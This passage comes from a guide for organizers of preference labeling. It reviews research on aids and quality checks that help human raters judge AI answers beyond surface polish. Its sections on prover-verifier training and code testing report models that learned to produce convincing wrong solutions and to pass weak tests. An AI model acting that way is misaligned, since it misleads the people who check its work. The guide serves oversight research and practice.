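which requires a to be above about 74%. The same calculation for explanations and passages in Si and colleagues' study gives 70%. An organizer who sends people only the cases that an AI finds hard will usually be below that level, and so should leave the verdict out. (The calculation assumes that people would respond in the same way to easier sentences, which neither study tested.)

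Every aid made raters slower, and they were slowest when given only search results, perhaps because there was so much to read. Raters paid per item would therefore earn less if they used the evidence properly.

The experiment also can't show whether quotations reduced surface bias, because raters judged single sentences and Jain and colleagues did not vary or analyze the sentences' length or tone.

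### What happened as raters gained practice

To get enough votes per sentence, Jain and colleagues reran the quotation experiment and opened it to everyone who had taken part before. The raters' majority was now right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, the best result in the study.

The earlier figure of 89.3% came from people who were newer to the task, so the quotations can't explain all of the difference between the two. In a third wave, raters without help were individually right on 74.1% of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Raters in the repeated quotation experiment had done hardly any better, at 75.1%. Practice probably explains much of the rise, although people who came back may also have been better raters from the start.

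By the third wave, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Combined accuracy was 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. The full output with confidence scores now lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. An aid that helps new raters may therefore stop helping or even reduce their accuracy a few months later, so the organizer should periodically retest it against no help.

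### Written critiques

A critique points out a possible error, and the rater decides whether it is real. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries. People who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had written into summaries to mislead readers.

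*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) applied the idea to computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred critiques from a model called CriticGPT to human-written ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and found about as many real ones. Jain and colleagues point out that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

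Imaginary errors become a bigger problem as the answers improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, it raises 24 justified objections and 14 unjustified ones, so 37% of its objections are mistaken. If only 10 of 100 are wrong, it raises 8 justified objections and 18 unjustified ones, so 69% are mistaken. The critic's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, a rater who trusts it will reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

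A fluent critique of a correct answer is also a surface cue, because a rater sees the objection immediately but may need an hour to find out that it is false. Longer answers give a critic more to object to, so raters who count objections could favor short answers regardless of quality.

### Debate

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Each adviser has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which should save the judge some of the work of finding them.

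In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about long stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters in a similar setup. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

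These judges depended on the debaters for information. Jain and colleagues conclude from the research that debate helps little when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Parrish and colleagues, for example, found no benefit from one or two rounds of debate when people could search the passage themselves.

Jain and colleagues' own version, which showed raters two opposing fact-checks, didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. They note that they hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much to read as with any other form of help, so some may have ignored the fact-checks.

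A debate can also fail when one side invents evidence, as happened with the two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' study. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third for career wins. The explanation against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but the explanation in favor repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia, and some people believed it. People said they had chosen the side with the stronger argument in 41.8% of cases, and a confident invention can easily seem stronger. A debate needs some way for the judge to confirm quotations, such as the automatic check on GopherCite's quotes.

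Debate could reduce the effect of polish, because both sides can be equally fluent. But these studies measured how often judges were right, and none compared how much length or tone swayed judges with and without a debate.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of giving raters an aid. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this for school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, after finding that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow.

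Their method trains a small verifier model to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model then learns two roles. It earns a reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeats.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate on the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones. Training that makes correct work easier to verify can therefore also make mistakes more convincing. Learning to trust a clear, step-by-step layout would help a rater judge the helpful model's solutions but badly mislead them about the sneaky model's.

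### Citations that nobody opens

A citation reduces bias only if the rater reads it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted its answers, which were at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations. Some of those who saw citations got irrelevant links taken from other people's questions.

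People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People only had to hold the mouse over a citation's number to see its web address, but they did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubtful people are more likely to check.

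Paid raters might look at the sources more often than these participants, who were not told to verify anything. But the random citations show that the mere presence of a source can act as a surface cue.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12,652 votes on real questions, each comparing two answers from AI systems that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. On the study's standardized scale, a one-unit lead in supporting citations raised an answer's expected share of the votes from 50% to 57%, and a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations had almost exactly the same effect.

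Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked, and each user voted according to their own purpose.

The study also found that the association between length and votes was less than half as strong for simple factual questions as for the whole dataset. Length may matter less when checking is easy, but people may also just want short answers to simple questions, and the analysis had no comparison group that saw the same answers without sources.

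### Suggested labels and persuasive explanations

Suggested labels can influence raters even when they review every item. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to excerpts from community conversations. In one of the two collections, the majority of five unassisted workers had chosen only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't make them noticeably more cautious.

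The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. They also inflated GPT-4's score for agreement with the human labels (F1, where 1 is perfect), which rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. The task was subjective, so the unassisted labels weren't necessarily more correct, but the result is a good reason not to evaluate a model with labels it suggested. Agreement among workers also rose, so a consistency check would have made the copied labels look like an improvement.

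The tone of an aid may matter less than its presence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict, from a table of facts, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

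Explanations didn't improve accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. Making the explanation more persuasive didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide with the extreme version. The participants were predicting facts about individuals rather than comparing answers, so the study provides little evidence about how a confident tone in the answer itself affects raters.

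### Choosing an aid for factual claims

When raters check factual claims, the evidence favors showing them short quotations with a link to the full source, and leaving out the AI's verdict. Someone other than the model that wrote the answer should choose the quotations and look for evidence both for and against each claim. Otherwise the model can pick quotations that make its answer look right.

Showing raters the same evidence for both answers would also help. If each answer comes with its own citations, the one with more looks better researched. In the Everest example, a single extract giving the boiling point at 8,849 metres would let the rater check both numbers, and neither answer would gain from having a source attached. This is untested, but it removes the cue that misled people in Ding and colleagues' study.

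If raters will see an AI verdict, they should record their own judgment first. An opinion piece, the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it even when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance. But a rater who makes that first judgment without evidence may still rely on polish.

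### Choosing an aid for code

To judge code, a rater needs a way to run the program and a set of tests that someone else wrote. Raters who write their own tests tend to write too few, and the model in Wen and colleagues' study learned to pass the simple tests that raters favored.

If a faulty program gives the wrong output for 5% of possible inputs, three randomly chosen tests have a 14% chance of exposing the fault, and 50 have a 92% chance. A rater's own tests may do worse than random ones, because people try ordinary inputs first and faults often involve unusual ones, such as an empty list or a negative number. The prepared tests should include these cases. If the labels will train a model, the developer should also keep the tests out of the model's training rewards, or the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem.

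A critique of a program should come with an input that makes the program fail. The rater can then run the program on that input and see whether the bug is real, which takes seconds and doesn't depend on how convincing the critique sounds. A program can still pass every test and ignore part of the request, so the rater should also compare what it does with what the user asked for.

### Choosing an aid for long documents

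When raters check a summary against a long report, the most useful aid is probably a set of passages from the report beside each claim. Krishna and colleagues gave their raters suggested passages in this way. The rater also needs the full document and a search box, because the suggestions will sometimes miss something. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. At that rate, a summary with 25 claims would have four or five for which the suggested evidence was incomplete. (Si and colleagues chose claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence, so simpler claims might do better.)

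These passages won't reveal omissions. The New Hampshire piece recommends an approach that could help raters find them, in which experts decide which information matters and an AI system finds where each answer mentions it. Someone who has read the report could list its ten most important findings before seeing any summary. The software would then show the matching sentence for each finding, or a blank if it found none. Raters should check the blanks themselves, since the software may miss a finding that the summary words differently.

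## Checking the labels while the work is under way

Raters may choose between answers without reading the relevant passage shown beside each claim, so the organizer has to check during the project whether they are using the time and help they have. The usual controls are attention checks, agreement between raters, repeated comparisons, gold questions and timing logs. Most of these are good at catching raters who click at random, but a rater who reads both answers and picks the more polished one will often pass.

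### Attention checks

An attention check is an item with an obvious correct label. Hosking and colleagues used their mismatched answers, written for a different prompt, as attention checks. Raters scored these below the answers shown beside them over 97% of the time.

Raters could pass the check just by reading the request and the answer. Crowdworkers in the study's next experiment missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. A high pass rate is good evidence that raters read the text, but little evidence that they looked anything up.

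Some projects struggle even to find labelers who pass attention checks. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), 124 crowdworkers compared AI-written hotel highlights with the hotels' descriptions and marked any errors. One attention check described a hotel in Dubai as having "wonderful views across the Hudson River". Only 24% of the workers passed both checks, even though the researchers had recruited native English speakers with approval rates above 90%, run three pilot studies, and offered a bonus of £4.60 an hour on top of the £8 base rate for passing both.

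Experts at the hotel company then reviewed 60 of the errors the workers had marked and found that 32 weren't errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as unsupported. A check with a glaring error won't catch this other way of avoiding verification, because a rater who marks everything will mark the glaring error too. Some checks should therefore contain no errors.

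Strict screening doesn't guarantee careful work either. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, kept only the 165 crowdworkers who passed every attention and bot check. Each worker sorted 20 political texts by a written rule, such as whether a speech presented climate change as a security threat. The three researchers also coded the texts carefully themselves, and the workers agreed with them less than recent AI models did. Three of the 165 workers gave the same answer to all 20 texts.

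### Agreement between raters

Organizers often have several people label the same comparison and treat agreement as a sign of quality. If each rater independently picks the correct answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The result is the same for p = 80% and p = 20%, so raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right. The table shows four invented groups. The correct answer is the more polished one in half of their comparisons and the less polished one in the other half.

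| Raters (invented data) | Accuracy, correct answer polished | Accuracy, wrong answer polished | Average accuracy | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check most claims | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Check some, otherwise follow polish | 90% | 40% | 65% | 67% |
| Nearly always follow polish | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The raters who nearly always choose the more polished response agree with each other most, although their accuracy is no better than chance. Agreement also doesn't distinguish the first two groups, whose accuracy differs by 15 percentage points. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, since kappa is 0.36 for the raters who check most claims and 0.64 for those who nearly always choose the more polished response.

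Agreement can also be high because labelers miss most of the errors. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain errors, but two labelers each mark only a random 4% of the answers as wrong. They will still agree on about 92% of the answers.

Low agreement between raters may point to random clicking, unclear instructions or answers of similar quality. Raters can also agree because they share a mistake, so high agreement is reassuring only if the organizer has some other reason to think this isn't happening.

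### Repeating the same comparison

An organizer can also show a rater the same comparison twice and count how often the two choices match. Liu and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. In their coin-flip model, c is the share of comparisons that a rater treats carefully, and δ is the chance that a careful rater is unsure enough to guess on the second showing. The probability of a match is

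½ + c(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful matches 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time 72.5%, and one who always flips a coin 50%.

The method needs no expert or answer key, and it doesn't penalize raters for unusual taste, as comparing their labels with an expert's would. Liu and colleagues calculated error rates from real preference datasets and found that repeats could outperform even an ideal expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when most comparisons were close.

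But the model assumes that every careless label is a coin flip. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice both times and score 100%, higher than the careful rater's 95%. Swapping the answers' positions for the second showing wouldn't change that.

A more useful repeat would show raters the same correct and wrong answers with the polish moved from one to the other, after a gap long enough for them to forget the first version. Raters who check the facts should choose the same answer again, while those who follow polish should switch. This would adapt the two-by-two test to individual raters, but none of these studies tried it.

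People's choices can be unstable even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them, and the other didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

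The researchers then built their preference model from the strong preferences, which people had repeated more reliably. In those comparisons, extra headings and greater length best predicted which answer won. People can therefore choose consistently and still be following visible features. The headings may have come with better content, though, and most of these choices were probably matters of taste. The sample was also small, at ten people, and these results don't show how many of them checked facts.

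### Asking raters to explain their choices

Several projects described in earlier sections required raters to write a reason for each label. A rater who has to explain a choice may think harder about it, but the explanation is weak evidence that they checked anything.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After some of the choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." In 91% of these 200 trials, people didn't mention the swap in their justification, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

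One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Justifications for swapped answers were about as long as those for unswapped answers and took about as much time to write, so neither length nor writing time would have revealed the swaps. But people probably missed fewer than 91% of the swaps, because about 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and some described it in a later questionnaire without having objected at the time.

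The swap came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. Many of the answers were short, and people may not have cared much which they had picked. Wu also didn't test people who looked up the facts before choosing, and they might remember their choices better. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people can write a plausible account of an answer's accuracy without having verified it. A request for the source they used and the sentence that settled the question would be harder to answer without checking.

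### Removing inconsistent raters

An organizer may want to drop the labels of raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of doing this on ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

The filter that flipped nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts pushed them toward "harmful", because the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so an organizer can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

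The result shows that filtering matters, but it can't show that filtering makes labels more accurate, because harm ratings have no answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. On factual comparisons, a consistency filter would keep every rater who reliably picks the longer answer. It might also remove a rater who missed an error the first time and found it the second.

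An organizer can't count on finding bad labels after training, either, because the usual accuracy figure may barely change. Wu reversed random labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, the reward model relied more on length, and the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

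### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions can measure accuracy directly. Liu and colleagues say the right answer should be certain, because a wrong label isn't evidence of carelessness if careful people split evenly. They also say gold questions should look like the rest of the work, so that raters can't recognize them.

To find candidates, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model. If the model gives the first answer a probability p̂ of being preferred, its certainty is

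2 × |½ − p̂|,

which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for complete confidence. They select the most certain pairs, and suggest having experts review them. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of its most certain tenth.

They also tested the second criterion in the experiment that offered a bonus for passing two gold questions. Participants chose the safer of two answers to questions such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Half got ordinary-looking gold questions, and the other half got the same questions with an added line stating which answer to select. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining questions.

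| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones by about 4 points more, but with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Raters also had little to verify, since anyone can see whether an answer explains how to smuggle weapons.

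For factual work, a comparison should count as "certain" only if someone has established the answer. It isn't enough that readers can see it at a glance. The Everest comparison meets that standard. A reward model is a poor tool for finding such pairs because, if it has learned to favor polish, its confidence will tend to be highest when the better answer is also the more polished one. A rater can pass those questions without checking a fact.

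A third criterion is needed to detect raters who read but don't verify. In some gold questions, the wrong answer must be the more polished one. About half is a sensible share. If the wrong answer were more polished in every gold question, raters who saw their results could learn to pick the plainer answer. The organizer should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, because an average would hide the difference.

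An expert can write these pairs by adding a realistic error to a long, confident answer and matching it with a short, correct one. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, because raters can more easily identify and share a smaller set.

### Timing logs and chatbots

Timing logs can identify some labels that raters submitted without careful verification. If the fastest careful rater in a pilot needed three minutes to verify a comparison, a rater who submitted a label after 20 seconds almost certainly didn't do the same work. A long time is weaker evidence that a rater did verify the comparison. Recording whether the rater opened the source or ran the program is more informative, although a rater can open a page without reading it.

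A rater may also have spent the time asking a chatbot which answer is better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. These figures concern writing, so the share of raters who use chatbots to compare answers could be much higher or lower.

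Raters who use a chatbot can pass the other controls. Two of the AI models that Schmidtová and colleagues tried passed the attention check that most of their crowdworkers failed. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree with one another, even when it is wrong. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4's overall choices favored long answers with several minor errors even more than the crowdworkers' did.

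Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that the chatbot may well be more accurate than the rater on some tasks. But the organizer would then be paying for a human judgment and getting an AI's, which they could have collected directly for less.

Software that detects AI-written text can't check a label that is a single click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead compare workers' answers with one another after accounting for what a language model would have answered. Suppose two raters often agree, and their comparisons are sorted by whether a chatbot prefers answer A or answer B. If the raters agree no more than expected by chance within each group, the chatbot's preferences explain their agreement. If they still agree more than that, they probably share some information beyond the chatbot's preferences.

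That shared information may not be about correctness. Two labelers who both like long answers would still agree after this adjustment, unless the chatbot's choices reflected the same preference. The method targets copying, so an organizer would still need gold questions to detect labelers' reliance on polish.

Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent copying by disabling copy and paste and adding a hidden text field that only bots would fill in. Neither measure stops a rater from photographing the screen. An organizer could also run the gold questions through popular chatbots and keep some that the chatbots get wrong. A rater who repeatedly makes the same mistakes as one chatbot may be using it. The match doesn't prove this, since the same polished answer can mislead both people and chatbots, but it is a reason to ask the rater.

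### A weekly audit

Liu and colleagues' work on monitoring shows why experts can't review every rater. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, experts would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels to reliably tell a fully careful rater from a less careful one. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, experts would have to redo 10 to 50 percent of that week's work.

Gold questions, which have known answers, can detect a large problem with fewer labels. Suppose 20 raters each label 200 comparisons a week, and 20 of each rater's comparisons, a tenth of the work, are gold questions. If the wrong answer is the polished one in ten of those 20, the organizer gets 200 such labels a week across the project.

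For an accuracy of p on n labels, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% accuracy, 200 labels give a margin of about 5.5 percentage points, and one rater's ten labels give about 25. The organizer should therefore judge the project every week but be slower to judge individuals. (Repeated questions and raters make the project's real margin somewhat wider.)

The thresholds should come from a pilot. If careful raters with enough time get 80% of these questions right, a weekly project result below about 74% deserves investigation. The organizer could also flag any rater who gets five or fewer of the ten right. That would catch about 83% of raters whose true accuracy is 40%, and wrongly flag about 3% of those whose true accuracy is 80%.

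Even so, a group of 20 good raters has nearly a 50% chance of at least one false alarm each week. A rater who fails once should therefore get ten new questions rather than be dismissed. Only about one good rater in 1,000 would fail both rounds, compared with 70% of raters with 40% accuracy.

An expert should also check about 50 ordinary comparisons chosen at random, including unanimous ones, without seeing the raters' choices. At ten minutes each, this takes just over eight hours. If the expert finds the wrong answer won in five of the 50, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 22%. That range is too wide for tracking small changes, but the check can show that the gold questions are easier than the real work.

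The right response to a failed audit depends on where the errors are.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One rater fails twice | The rater isn't checking or lacks the knowledge | Pause the rater, go over the missed errors, and have others relabel the recent work |
| Most raters do badly only when the wrong answer is polished | Raters are relying on polish | Allow more time or supply evidence, then relabel the week's factual comparisons |
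| Most raters do badly on both kinds | The errors are too hard to find, or the answer key is wrong | Recheck the key, then send similar prompts to specialists |
| Raters do well on gold questions, but the expert finds many wrong winners | Raters recognize the gold questions, or the questions are too easy | Replace them with harder ones based on current work |

If many raters start failing in the same week, the organizer should look first for a change in the deadline, pay or instructions. Replacing the raters won't help if the new ones work under the same conditions. The organizer should also keep each week's labels out of training until the audit is finished, because relabeling a batch is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.
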